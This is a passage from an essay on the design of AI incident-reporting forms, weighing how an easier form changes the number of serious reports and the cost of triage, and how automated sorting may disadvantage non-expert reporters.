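Another reply is that an easier form can bring in more useful reports even if they make up a smaller share of the total. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports a month, 50 of them serious, and staff spend six minutes on each, or 100 hours in total. With an easier form, it receives 3,000 reports, 100 of them serious. The share of serious reports falls from 5 to 3.3 per cent, but their number doubles. Reading everything would take another 200 hours, or four hours for each extra serious report, which seems reasonable if some of those reports concern people losing their homes.

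The reply fails if the developer adds no staff, because in the same 100 hours they can read only a third of the reports. If they pick these at random, they will find about 33 serious ones, fewer than the 50 they found with the harder form. To find 50 again, they need a way of sorting that puts at least half of the serious reports into the third they read.

FLARE-AI's opening questions and categories are meant to help with this, but this kind of sorting favours people who know what to write. A security researcher will name the model, choose the right category and attach steps to reproduce the flaw. The caseworker's report has "unknown" beside the model and the cause, and software that treats missing details as a sign of poor quality would rank it near the bottom. Developers could reduce this risk by having staff read a random sample of low-ranked reports each month and count the serious ones.
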